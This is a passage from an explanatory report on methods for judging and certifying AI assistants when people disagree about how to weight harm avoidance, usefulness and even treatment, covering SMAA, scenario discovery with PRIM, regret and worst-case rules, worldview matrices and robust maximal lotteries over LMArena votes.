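| Three independent numbers from 0 to 1, divided by their sum | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| Evenly, for min-max scaled scores | 75.2% | 24.8% |
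| Evenly, for min-max scaled scores, with D in place of C | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| Evenly, for the raw scores, with usefulness entered twice | 29.7% | 70.3% |

None of these evaluators has taken an explicit position on values, yet B's share ranges from about 25% to 70%. As in the rescaling example, replacing C with the weaker assistant D shifts the result towards B. Tervonen warns against arbitrary scaling for this reason.

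The last row shows that the list of criteria matters too. In the elevator study, four of the six criteria measured waiting and journey times, and their errors were closely related. Evenly spread weights would have given passenger service two-thirds of the total on average, so the researchers required weights of at least 0.1 on cost and on floor space. This reduced the imbalance, but choosing 0.1 was another judgement about what should count.

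Similar problems arise when evaluators vary how much each score is worth. *On generating utility functions in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, by Dias and Vetschera, examines a method that draws random values, sorts them and assigns them in order to the scores that occur in the data. In one example, most options score in the lower part of a 0 to 100 scale, and a score of 50 is worth 0.82 on average. In another, most score in the upper part, and a score of 50 is worth 0.18 on average. The other options' scores therefore determine what a 50 is worth, even though the method makes no assumption about it. Dias and Vetschera propose fixing a value near the middle of the scale first and then filling in each half.

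### Replacing the even spread

Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, object that equal probability for all admissible weights "is not necessarily true". They ask a person to compare some of the options and use the answers to find a reference set of weights. They then give each sampled set of weights a probability that falls with its distance from the reference. They choose how quickly it falls to make the person's stated preferences as probable as possible.

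An earlier method let people express only a tendency to prefer one option, but it could give nearly identical weight vectors very different probabilities. Arcidiacono and colleagues use the same kind of answers but avoid these jumps in probability. In a simulation, *Modelling uncertainty in stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* found that SMAA with limited preference information came fairly close to the rankings that full information would give.

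These methods can improve a model of one person's values, but they don't show how values vary across a population. To find that out, an evaluator would need to survey the people whose values should count and draw weights from their answers. The resulting shares would describe those people, as far as the sample and survey method were sound.

Pelegrina and Pelissari (2026), in *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking*, change the distribution for a different reason. They give more influence to weights that produce a fairer ranking of groups. For each draw, they measure how unequally two groups appear near the top, then set

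f = largest disparity in any draw − disparity in this draw.

Rank acceptability becomes the sum of *f* over the draws that give a system a given rank, divided by the sum of *f* over all draws. This amounts to choosing a different distribution over the weights.

The test covered 179 countries and used forest area, carbon dioxide emissions, life expectancy and income. The aim was to give developing countries and advanced economies similar chances of reaching the top 20. The Solomon Islands' first-rank acceptability rose from 0.067 to 0.148, and Sweden's from 0.295 to 0.400. Sweden gained despite being an advanced economy, because the method rewards the fairness of the whole ranking, not a country's membership of a group.

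The case for this adjustment is strongest when a criterion is known to be biased. In one of the artificial datasets, a criterion representing institutional prestige gave one group of candidates an unearned advantage. The adjustment reduced that criterion's typical weight among draws that ranked the leading candidate first. But it could also hide group differences that are real and relevant to the question, so an evaluator who uses it should report the unadjusted shares as well.

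### The Global AI Index

*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, the reanalysis of country rankings mentioned earlier, applies SMAA to the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the media company Tortoise scored 62 countries on seven criteria. Tortoise gave research a weight of 0.26, commercial ventures 0.24, talent 0.15, development 0.14, infrastructure 0.11, operating environment 0.06 and government strategy 0.04. These weights partly reflect data quality, because Tortoise gave less weight to indicators with many gaps.

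The reanalysis drew random weights and ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws. It did this once with unrestricted weights and once with weights that kept Tortoise's order of importance.

| Country | Published rank | Unrestricted weights | Tortoise's order kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
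| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |

The top three places look secure, but the United Kingdom's fourth place depends on accepting Tortoise's priorities. Further down the ranking, moving just 0.01 of weight from operating environment to infrastructure makes Canada and South Korea swap places. Even with Tortoise's order of importance, 26% of all pairs of countries appear in the opposite order from the published ranking.

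The result of the unrestricted test also depends on how the researchers drew the weights. They describe drawing each of the seven independently between 0 and 1. One criterion then outweighs the other six combined in about one draw in 720, compared with one in nine if the draws cover the weight space evenly, so the test gives little evidence about people with a single overriding priority. Random weights also change how much related criteria count together. Countries' research scores correlate at about 0.85 with their scores on both commercial ventures and development. Together, these three criteria have 0.64 of Tortoise's weight but would average 0.43 under the random draws.

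The reanalysis recommends its own rankings as more robust because they are closer than the published ranking to the simulated rankings. With unrestricted weights, the median share of country pairs in the opposite order to the simulated rankings was about 10%, compared with 25% for the published ranking. This is weak evidence for the new rankings, because the researchers built them from simulations of the same kind. A ranking that summarises a set of simulated rankings will usually be close to them, whether or not anyone shares the values behind the weights.

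## Describing the value positions under which a verdict fails

B beats A in 40.9% of the weight space, and B's central weights describe its typical supporter. Neither figure shows the weights at which B starts to beat A, which a reader with definite priorities needs to know. Scenario discovery can find such borders. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed it in the 2000s to identify when a proposed policy would miss its goals. It is one step in robust decision making, which stress-tests strategies against many plausible futures (Lempert 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*).

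In scenario discovery, the analyst runs a model many times with different inputs, marks the runs in which the policy fails, and searches for a few simple conditions that most of the failures share. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, write that scenarios are hard to develop when the people involved have different interests and worldviews. Scenario discovery shows which of the disputed inputs affect the decision without requiring those people to agree. The same reasoning applies to disputes about values.

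### Coverage, density and interpretability

Conditions such as "growth above 0.5 and efficiency below 0.4" mark out a rectangular region of the possible inputs, which analysts call a box. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, judges a box by three measures. Two of them have exact definitions:

coverage = failures inside the box / all failures

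density = failures inside the box / all cases inside the box

Low coverage means many failures happen outside the boxes, and low density means the conditions often hold without a failure. The third measure, interpretability, has no agreed formula, but analysts usually count the boxes and the conditions in each. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) cites advice to use no more than three or four boxes, with two or three conditions each.

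Improving one measure usually worsens another. A larger box captures more failures but also more successes, and a closer fit to the failures requires more conditions or more boxes.

### Peeling, pasting and choosing

The most common search method is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. It works as follows:

1. Start with a box that contains every case.
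2. Peel. For each input, consider cutting off a thin slice of cases with the highest values or the lowest, often 5% of those left. Make the cut that most improves density, then repeat until the box reaches a minimum size.
3. Paste. Try putting thin slices back at the edges, in case the peeling went too far.
4. Choose. Plot the coverage and density of every box along the way, and pick one.

The method is "patient" because each cut removes so little that one poor choice does limited damage. Small cuts are harder to make on inputs that come in categories, such as the language of a prompt. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen illustrate this with 110 cases, 30 of them of interest, and two inputs, one with three categories and one that runs from 0 to 2. If PRIM makes the cut that leaves the highest density, it removes a whole category, including five cases of interest. If it makes the cut with the largest gain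 in density per case removed, it takes a thin slice off the numeric input instead. On a larger dataset with mixed inputs, the second rule gave boxes with better coverage and density.

A person has to do the last step, because no formula can determine how much coverage to give up for a given gain in density. An alternative method, Classification and Regression Trees (CART), avoids this choice by automatically splitting all the cases into boxes, but it often produces more boxes than people can easily use.

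### A renewable-energy policy

In 2010 Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert used PRIM to study a proposal for the United States to get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know under what conditions the policy would be unacceptably expensive. They varied nine uncertain inputs over 882 runs of an economic model and marked the 10% in which the policy cost the most.

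EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* repeats the analysis on the original data and gets slightly different numbers. Of the 882 runs, 89 counted as costly. The chosen box has four conditions.

| Input | Range tested | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass | 450 to 1,000 million tons | at most 756 |
| Price of backstop biomass | $90 to $200 per ton | at least $150 |
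| Elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | between −0.42 and −0.2 |
| Biofuel production cost | $67 to $134 per unit | at least $73 |

The policy tends to be expensive when cheap biomass is scarce, the backstop price is high and drivers respond weakly to fuel prices. The box defined by these conditions contains 87 runs, of which 67 are costly (a density of 77%), and it captures 75% of all costly runs (its coverage).

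PRIM can add a condition that fits only chance variation in the data, so Bryant and Lempert tested each one. The test removes a condition and checks whether chance could explain the higher density with it. Without the condition on production cost, the box has 95 runs, 68 of them costly, a density of 71.6%. With it, the box has 87 runs, 67 of them costly. If each of those 87 runs had a 71.6% chance of being costly, at least 67 would be costly about 16% of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. For the other three conditions, the probabilities are below 0.00001. Analysts call these figures quasi-p values because an ordinary significance test assumes that the conditions were not chosen for their effect on the same data, as PRIM's were.

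A page from the original paper, reproduced in Lempert (2016), *Modeling Uncertainty in IAV*, gives the figure for production cost as 0.19. Bryant and Lempert nevertheless included production cost in their scenario. When they reran PRIM on random subsets of the data, it set a limit on production cost 90% of the time, so the two checks conflict. Including the condition makes little difference here, since it rules out less than a tenth of the tested range. EMA Workbench drops it, which gives 76% coverage and 72% density.

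That leaves 21 costly runs among the 787 outside the box. A search for a second box found none good enough, so almost a quarter of the costly runs have no simple description.

PRIM searches for boxes with high density, and the analyst considers coverage and interpretability afterwards. Kwakkel (2019), in *A generalized many‐objective optimization approach for scenario discovery*, treats all three as goals from the start. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of boxes, alters and recombines them, and retains those that no other box beats on every goal. It rejects any box with a condition that fails the significance test, which limits overfitting. The algorithm did slightly better on all three goals than an improved version of PRIM that searches many small groups of inputs separately, but both methods found essentially the same regions. Since it also takes much more computing, the case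 for it is stronger when the analyst has further goals, such as finding boxes that differ from one another.

### Searching the weight space

An evaluator can apply scenario discovery to an alignment verdict by treating each weight vector as a case and each reversal of the verdict as a failure. No published study appears to have done this. Ter Horst and colleagues list health systems, climate adaptation, tourism and logistics among the method's applications, but not AI evaluation.

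Suppose an evaluator tests the verdict that A beats B on 10,000 weight vectors drawn evenly from the triangle, and the verdict fails in about 4,090 of them. If PRIM repeatedly removes the 5% of remaining draws with the lowest weight on usefulness, 15 cuts leave only draws that give usefulness at least 32% of the weight, and 20 cuts raise that minimum to 40%. A much larger cut might raise the minimum from 38% straight to 43%. Pasting could then restore the draws between 40% and 43% without lowering the share of remaining draws in which the verdict fails, because it fails in all the restored ones.

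The table gives exact figures for the whole triangle.

| Condition | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 41% |
| Usefulness counts at least 31.8% | 100% | 88% |
| Usefulness counts at least 36% | 97% | 97% |
| Usefulness counts at least 40% | 88% | 100% |

Adding a second condition doesn't improve the description. Requiring at least 35% for usefulness and at most 50% for harm avoidance gives 95% coverage and 98% density, the same as a single cutoff at 37%.

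The outer cuts, at 31.8% and 40%, are the two ends of the straight boundary between A and B. A critic of A can use the 40% row, where the density of 100% means that the box contains no wins for A. The 31.8% row is more useful to A's developer, because its coverage of 100% means that no failures lie outside the box. A reader who only wants a rule of thumb might prefer 36%, which is wrong for a few people on each side.

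Any of these conditions is more useful than the statement that A loses under 41% of weights, because readers can use it to check whether the verdict holds under their own priorities. A hospital that mainly wants an assistant to avoid harm can see that the verdict holds for it, while a software company that gives usefulness half the weight can see that the verdict fails. A divided committee also has less to settle, because its members don't need to agree on all three weights if they agree that usefulness should count for less than 31.8%.

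The conditions are also less sensitive to how the evaluator draws the weights. If the evaluator draws weights evenly for min-max scaled scores, the verdict fails in only 25% of draws. Converted back to weights on the raw scores, the two outer cuts stay at 31.8% and 40%. The lower cut still has 100% coverage, but its density falls from 88.0% to 85.5%. The higher cut still has 100% density, but its coverage falls from 88.0% to 81.7%. An evaluator who wants a statement that doesn't depend on the sampling should therefore use a box with full coverage or full density.

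The significance test matters less here than it did for the energy policy. Bryant and Lempert had 882 runs, but an evaluator can draw a million weight vectors with little computation, enough that even a trivial condition will pass the test. The size of the gain in density is a better reason to keep a condition than its quasi-p value.

Comparing two systems by a weighted sum doesn't really require PRIM, because the boundary already gives the cuts. A search becomes useful when there are many systems to compare, when the scoring rule is more complicated, or when something other than the weights can vary.

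### Weights, test conditions and pass marks together

A verdict can fail because people have different values, because the test was too easy, or because someone set the pass mark too low. Varying one of these at a time can hide how they combine. In a precedent from energy policy, Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen ran a model of Europe's power system 20,000 times, varying 46 inputs together, to see when emissions trading performs poorly. The inputs included economic growth, the date of a nuclear ban, and the weights investors give to considerations such as cost and familiarity with a technology.

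The same approach can test the verdict that A passes. Suppose a second set of prompts, written to provoke harmful answers, lowers A's harm avoidance score from 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves its other scores unchanged. The evaluator draws weights evenly from the triangle, draws a pass mark between 0.70 and 0.80, and uses the ordinary prompts in half the cases and the provocative ones in the other half. A fails in 53% of these cases. The table shows four possible descriptions of the failures.

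| Conditions | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Provocative prompts | 68% | 72% |
| Provocative prompts, pass mark at least 0.75 | 43% | 92% |
| Provocative prompts, usefulness counts at least 25% | 49% | 93% |
| Ordinary prompts, usefulness counts at least 50% | 21% | 89% |

The second row has no condition on the weights because, with provocative prompts and a pass mark of 0.75 or more, A fails under nearly all value positions. Its only score above 0.75 is for even treatment. People who disagree about A here would do better to discuss whether the prompts are realistic and the pass mark is fair than to negotiate over weights. On ordinary prompts, most failures come from giving usefulness a high weight, so values are worth discussing.

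The last two rows don't overlap, so the evaluator can use both. Together they cover 71% of the failures with a density of 92%. This means A will probably fail if usefulness counts for at least half, or for at least a quarter when the prompts are provocative. This description is much more informative than the overall failure rate of 53%, which would change if the evaluator used provocative prompts in a tenth of the cases instead of half.

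Changing weights or pass marks only requires arithmetic, but each new test condition means running the AI systems again. *REDS* (2019) trains an intermediate statistical model on the runs already available and uses its predictions for many more cases as the data for PRIM. This cut the number of runs needed by 75% on average. An evaluator using this method would need to check the statistical model's predictions near the boundary, where a small error reverses the verdict.

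### Where boxes describe failures badly

The box for A and B fits well because A's leads on harm avoidance and even treatment are similar, at 0.20 and 0.14. How people divide the remaining weight between those two values makes little difference, so a single limit on usefulness captures most of the pattern. A box fits other comparisons less well. If two assistants are equal on even treatment, and the first leads by 0.20 on harm avoidance but trails by 0.20 on usefulness, the first loses whenever usefulness has more weight than harm avoidance. The condition that usefulness has at least a third of the weight has 78% coverage and 88% density. Adding the condition that harm avoidance has at most a third raises density to 100% but lowers coverage to 67%.

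ter Horst and colleagues measured the same difficulty on artificial data. They scattered 10,000 points, marked those in a rectangle tilted by 45 degrees, and blurred its edges slightly. PRIM's best compromise was a box with a coverage of 79% and a density of 80%. CART used three boxes to reach 70% and 86%. A newer kind of tree that can make slanted cuts reached 80% and 84%, but it split the rectangle into two regions and missed the four simple lines that define it.

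Another remedy is to rotate the inputs before running PRIM, which the EMA Workbench's *prim* software can do. The resulting conditions limit mixtures of inputs, such as 0.6 times one weight minus 0.4 times another, which are hard for most people to interpret. A plain difference between two weights is easy to understand, so an evaluator could give PRIM the difference between each pair of weights as an extra input. PRIM could then find the condition "usefulness counts for more than harm avoidance", which describes the failures above exactly and is simpler than the box with two limits.

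Weights that sum to 1 cause a different problem, because limiting one of them also limits the others. The search for failures of "A beats B" can start equally well by removing the draws with the lowest weights on usefulness, the highest on harm avoidance or the highest on even treatment, since each cut removes only draws in which A wins. If the software trims harm avoidance first, the final description may require a weight of at least 40% on usefulness and at most 60% on harm avoidance. The second limit is redundant because it follows from the first. Removing each condition in turn and checking whether the box changes will reveal any that are redundant.

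A condition can also be based on a weight that is not the main reason the verdict fails. A loses in 63% of the draws in which harm avoidance counts for at most 20%, compared with 41% overall, mainly because usefulness tends to have a higher weight in those draws. If the weight taken from harm avoidance went to even treatment instead, A's lead would shrink by only 0.006 for each 0.10 moved. The evaluator can reduce this problem by replacing the weights with independent quantities before the search, as with Sobol' indices.

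Coverage and density also depend on the range of weights sampled. If no weight may exceed 0.40, A still loses in 34% of draws, but the condition that usefulness counts for at least 40% captures almost none of them. The lowest cut with a density of 100% is now 37.3%, with a coverage of 74%, and the highest with a coverage of 100% is 35.2%, with a density of 81%. These cuts are correct for the restricted set but would mislead someone who gives even treatment a weight of 0.65 and usefulness 0.35. Those weights lie outside the set, and A narrowly loses to B under them even though usefulness falls below both cuts. An evaluator who publishes a condition should therefore also publish the range of weights used to derive it.

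Failures can also lie in separate parts of the weight space. A system that is good at everything may lose first place to one rival when usefulness gets the most weight, and to another when harm avoidance does. A single box around both sets of weights would also include the weights between them, under which the system wins. PRIM can fail in such cases when there are many inputs, according to *Unsupervised Bump Hunting Using Principal Components* (2014). The usual remedy is to set aside the cases in one box and search again. On a region shaped like a barbell, ter Horst and colleagues obtained two boxes with a combined density of 93% but coverage of only 68%, because neither box included the bar.

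## Choosing and certifying when people disagree about weights

A hospital and a software company can pick different assistants based on their own priorities. But a government that buys one assistant for all its offices, or an auditor who certifies one for general use, has to decide for people who disagree about the weights and may never agree. There are several methods for making this decision, but they don't all lead to the same choice between A and B.

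### Stress-test the options, then improve them

Scenario discovery is one step in robust decision making, which RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* presents as a way to make good decisions when people don't agree on predictions. The National Research Council's *Sustainable Water and Environmental Management in the California Bay-Delta* (2012) describes the whole method as a loop:

1. Frame the problem. List the uncertain factors that people dispute, the available choices, the measures of success, and the models that connect them.
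2. Propose one or a few strategies.
3. Stress-test each strategy in many different scenarios.
4. Find the vulnerabilities, meaning the conditions under which a promising strategy fails.
5. Revise. See which alternatives do better under those conditions, use them to design a strategy that hedges against failure, and test again.

The fifth step can make the dispute about weights less important. A disappoints people who care most about usefulness, and B those who care most about harm avoidance. Suppose the developer retrains A to refuse fewer requests, and the resulting compromise assistant scores 0.88 on harm avoidance, 0.78 on usefulness and 0.76 on even treatment. Its lowest score is above the pass mark of 0.75, so it passes under every weight vector, unlike A or B.

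Counting first places would not show this. When all three assistants are compared, A comes first in 41.1% of the weight space, the compromise in 32.7% and B in 26.2%, so an evaluator who went by that count would still pick A.

In the many-objective form of the method, people see the trade-offs before they say what they want. *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (Singh, Reed and Keller, 2015) applies it to an imaginary town that profits from polluting its lake with phosphorus. Too much phosphorus pushes the lake past a tipping point, whose exact location is unknown. A search algorithm looks for strategies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. After comparing these strategies, the townspeople state the lowest performance they would accept on each objective. The analyst then checks which strategies still meet those levels when the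 assumptions about the lake change.

Singh and colleagues favour this order because people may not know at the outset how their goals interact or what is achievable, and fixing weights in advance can keep them from finding out. In their test, the strategy that maximised a single measure of expected benefit did much worse on every objective once the assumptions changed.

If few or no strategies meet the minimum levels, Singh and colleagues let the townspeople lower those levels or redefine the problem. That is reasonable while a developer is still designing an assistant, because people are still learning what is possible. In certification, the same rule would let a developer whose assistant failed ask for an easier test.

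### Regret, worst cases and good-enough scores

If the developer can't build the compromise assistant, someone still has to choose between A and B. One approach is to minimise regret, which is how far a chosen system falls short of the best available one under given weights:

regret of system i at w = (highest S(w) of any system) − Sᵢ(w).

The minimax regret rule picks the system whose largest regret is smallest. The worst-case rule uses scores instead of regret and picks the system with the highest minimum score. Satisficing picks the system that scores at or above some acceptable level for the most positions.

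With weighted sums, the largest regret and the lowest score both occur at corners of the admissible set. If the evaluator admits the whole triangle, each corner gives one criterion all the weight, so both values can be read from the table of scores. A's largest regret is 0.30, when usefulness has all the weight, and B's is 0.20, when harm avoidance has all the weight.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
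|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights ranked first | 59.1% | 40.9% | 0% | A |
| Average regret | 0.041 | 0.054 | 0.191 | A |
| Maximum regret | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |
| Worst-case score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.55 | B |
| Share of weights with a score of at least 0.75 | 67.9% | 62.5% | 0% | A |
| Share of weights with a score of at least 0.70 | 85.7% | 92.6% | 0% | B |

Assistant A wins over more of the weight space, so it loses less often than B. But B has the better worst case and the smaller maximum regret, meaning its largest losing margin is smaller than A's.

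Average regret takes both into account. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) chooses a climate policy by its maximum regret across 100 possible states of the world and considers average regret as an alternative. For assistants, however, ranking by average regret is the same as ranking by average score, because the best available score under any given weights doesn't depend on which assistant the evaluator picks. If the weights are spread evenly, the average score equals the score at equal weights, where A leads by 0.013.

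The result of satisficing depends on the score required. B is acceptable under more of the weights than A if the required score is between 0.60 and about 0.735, but A is acceptable under more of them if the required score is higher. People who can't agree on weights may find it easier to agree on an acceptable score, but if they know the results, they know which assistant would do better at each score.

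The worst-case rule has a different weakness. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, points out that one scenario in which every option does badly can decide the result, even if the options hardly differ there. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth criterion, performance in rare languages, on which A scores 0.41 and B scores 0.40. A now has the better worst case because of a lead of 0.01, and B's lead of 0.30 on usefulness no longer matters. Regret avoids this problem because it only measures differences between the options, so the maximum regret is still 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B.

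But under the regret rule, the choice between two options can depend on a third, which Zachary calls "dubious". Suppose a rival company releases a specialist assistant that scores 1.00 on even treatment and 0.50 on the other two criteria. B's maximum regret rises from 0.20 to 0.34, because B trails the specialist by that much when even treatment has all the weight. A's stays at 0.30, so the rule now favours A, even though neither A nor B has changed and the rule would not select the specialist, whose maximum regret is 0.45. For this reason, *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) includes the menu of options in its definition of regret.

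The release of a new assistant can make false a certificate that B is never more than 0.20 behind the best assistant, but not one that B scores at least 0.66 under any weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that a regret guarantee for one set of policies doesn't generally carry over to another. Its method therefore estimates each stakeholder's weights, which remain usable when the available policies change.

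### The power of extreme positions

B has the advantage in the table because the table includes people who care about only one thing. If no weight may exceed 0.40, A has the lower maximum regret (0.024 against 0.076) and the higher worst score (0.750 against 0.744), so both rules favour A.

B has the smaller maximum regret only if a single criterion is allowed to count for more than about 74% of the total. Raising the limit from 70% to 80% therefore changes the choice from A to B, even if hardly anyone holds a view in that range. Worst-case rules give great influence to whoever decides how extreme a reasonable position can be, although they appear to avoid weighing people against each other.

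Zachary proves a stronger result for decisions along a scale, such as how much electricity capacity Britain should buy. If every scenario's cost curve is convex (its slope never decreases), two extreme scenarios determine the answer, whether the rule minimises the largest cost or the largest regret. The others have no effect unless they become more extreme than those two. The theorem would also apply to a developer deciding how readily an assistant should refuse requests, if each stakeholder's dissatisfaction curve were also convex. Two stakeholders, typically the most cautious and the most permissive, could then determine the setting, however many people held views in between.

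An evaluator can limit this influence by leaving out the most extreme weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) protects healthcare decisions against the worst case over a set of weights generated by language models. The set is a box bounded by percentiles of those weights for an outpatient clinic, and an interval that reflects sampling uncertainty for an emergency department.

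Leaving out extreme weights may exclude the views of the people with the most to lose. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, residents of heavily patrolled neighbourhoods might give equal treatment nearly all the weight, and a rule that discarded their view as an outlier would miss the main objection to the system. Asking why someone holds an extreme position would help in deciding whether to exclude it.

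### Solving the problem once for each worldview

People may also disagree about how the world works. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, address this with another version of the lake problem. They use the egalitarian, hierarchist and individualist worldviews from a theory of culture. Each worldview combines values with beliefs about the lake and preferences about policy. Hierarchists and individualists, for example, both want regulation that adapts to recent pollution levels and warnings.

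Lempert and Turner solve the problem separately for each worldview. They then build a "utopia–dystopia matrix", which shows how the strategies preferred under each worldview would perform if another were right. They use the matrix to look for adaptive strategies that people with different worldviews could each accept for their own reasons.

We can simplify the assistants' matrix by changing only its values. Suppose each of three groups gives its favourite criterion a weight of 0.60 and the other two criteria 0.20 each.

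| Assistant | Harm avoidance group | Usefulness group | Even treatment group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.790 |
| B | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.726 |
| Compromise | 0.836 | 0.796 | 0.788 |

The compromise assistant is no group's first choice, but each group rates it at most 0.026 below its favorite. By comparison, the usefulness group rates A 0.112 below its favorite, and the harm avoidance group rates B 0.088 below its own. A fuller version would let the groups disagree about facts too, such as how often a refusal prevents real harm, so the scores would differ between groups as well as the weights.

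The journal also published commentaries on the study. Stern (2021), in *On Modeling Worldviews in Quantitative Decision Support*, agrees that risk analysts need a way to deal with stakeholders who don't share concerns or basic perspectives. Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, argues that people can't settle deeply contested problems by agreeing on weights. Workshop participants may come closer to agreement, but they typically go back to their earlier views when they return to their own communities. A method that lets people keep their worldviews could therefore produce a more lasting compromise.

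Her evidence includes a three-year process in a small Italian town at risk of landslides. Researchers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three narratives. One group blamed overdevelopment of the mountain and called for parks and hiking trails, a second blamed heavier rain and called for concrete barriers, and a third stressed limited money and favoured moving a few homes if that was cheaper. Each group worked with technical experts on its own plan, and the groups then negotiated a compromise. Linnerooth-Bayer thinks Lempert and Turner's matrix would have helped in the negotiation.

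She also points out that sorting people into worldviews takes a lot of preparation, and that many people hold a mixture of them. Organisers must decide how far a worldview can depart from current science before they exclude it. She worries, too, that the mathematics might keep ordinary people from taking part, which would defeat the purpose. An AI company that tried this would face the same difficulties, and it would have a stake in how the worldviews were defined.

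Three worldviews may also be too few. *Value personas based quantitative decision support* (Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte, 2023) replaces them with 49 "value personas". Each persona gives low, medium or high importance to four values: wealth, novelty, following rules and protecting nature. Wealth and nature can't both be high or both be low, and the same goes for novelty and rules. That leaves seven combinations for each pair, or 49 (7 × 7) in total. Some personas that differed only slightly preferred quite different strategies, so testing a few typical positions could miss important disagreements.

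This is weak evidence about real people, because Schönwandt and colleagues chose the formulas that turned values into goals and adjusted them partly to make the goals more diverse. Their recreation of the original three worldviews also gave markedly different results from Lempert and Turner's. They used different optimisation software and stopped the search after 10,000 steps, though a preliminary test suggested that at least 20,000 were advisable. They didn't go on to look for a strategy that works for all 49 personas, so we don't know whether a compromise among three worldviews would also work for that many.

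### Robust lotteries

Instead of certifying one winner, an evaluator can certify a set. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, do this for leaderboards on which people vote for the better of two models' responses. They start from a table of margins. If people preferred model i to model j in wᵢⱼ comparisons, and j to i in wⱼᵢ, the margin is

Mᵢⱼ = (wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ) / (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ).

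A margin of 0.6 means i wins 80% of the time. A lottery p gives each model a probability of being selected. The maximal lottery, an older idea from voting theory, is the p with the best expected margin against its strongest opponent. On average, it wins at least half the time against any model or mixture of models.

The result depends on how much each group of voters counts, as an example with two languages shows.

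| Comparison | Win rate, English prompts | Win rate, Spanish prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 80% | 20% |

In English, model 1 beats both rivals and model 3 loses to both. In Spanish, the three models form a cycle in which each beats one rival and loses to the other. If English voters have 51% of the weight, model 1 wins overall and the maximal lottery always selects it. If they have 49%, model 3 narrowly beats model 1, and the lottery selects each of them 49.5% of the time and model 2 the remaining 1%.

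A robust lottery guards against such shifts. Khalaf and colleagues define a set 𝓜 of margin tables, one for each admissible weighting of the groups, and score a lottery by its worst result over all the tables and all opponents q:

V(p) = min over M in 𝓜, min over q, of pᵀMq.

The robust lottery is the p with the highest V. If any mixture of English and Spanish voters is admissible, it selects model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 one-third. Its expected win rate is at least 40% in both languages against any opponent. Model 1 alone guarantees only 20%, because it does badly against model 3 in Spanish. The lottery includes model 2 because it beats model 3 in both languages. However, the lottery guarantees English voters less than the 50% they would get from model 1 alone.

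Khalaf and colleagues prove that this is the only way of scoring lotteries that meets three conditions. First, without uncertainty, it must match the maximal lottery. Second, if the evaluator can't tell which of two sets of tables is right, a lottery's score must be the lower of its scores on the two. Third, small changes to the set must change the score only slightly. The second condition already assumes that only the worst case matters, so the proof gives no independent reason to care about worst cases.

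They tested the method on 37,109 votes comparing 23 models, cast by users of the leaderboard LMArena between April and July 2025. Of these votes, 26,172 were on English prompts, 4,842 on Polish, 3,530 on Russian and 2,565 on Chinese. With the votes pooled, the maximal lottery always selected Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When any mixture of the four languages was allowed, the robust lottery divided its probability among four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rate for the worst-served language and modestly lowered it for the best-served ones.

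The total number of votes makes the evidence that preferences differ by language look stronger than it is. In one of the sharpest disagreements, English voters preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while Polish, Russian and Chinese voters preferred Gemini. That comparison rests on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. When the researchers resampled the votes, OpenAI's o3 also received some of the probability, so the need for more than one model is more certain than which models belong in the set.

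The evaluator also has to decide how far the weights on the groups may shift. Khalaf and colleagues call this ρ, the share of the total weight that can move from some groups to others. At ρ = 0 the groups keep their share of the votes, and at ρ = 1 any mixture is admissible. To cover sampling error with probability 1 − δ, for K groups and n votes, they suggest

ρ = √(K/n) + √((2/n) × ln(2/δ)).

For the four languages and 95% confidence, this comes to about 0.024, so English would count for between 68% and 73%. Sampling error therefore can't justify admitting every mixture. Anyone who wants to admit them all has to argue that Chinese speakers deserve protection even though they cast only 7% of the votes, which is a value judgement.

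Khalaf and colleagues also prove that adding weaker copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities, so a developer can't change the outcome by entering many inferior versions. Leaderboards usually rank models by the Bradley–Terry method, which gives each model a single strength score, and duplicating a model can change that ranking. A service that knows what language a user writes in could give each language its own best model instead of using a lottery. A lottery is more useful when the service can't tell groups of users apart, though some users would then get a model they like less by chance.

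### Hard limits instead of weights

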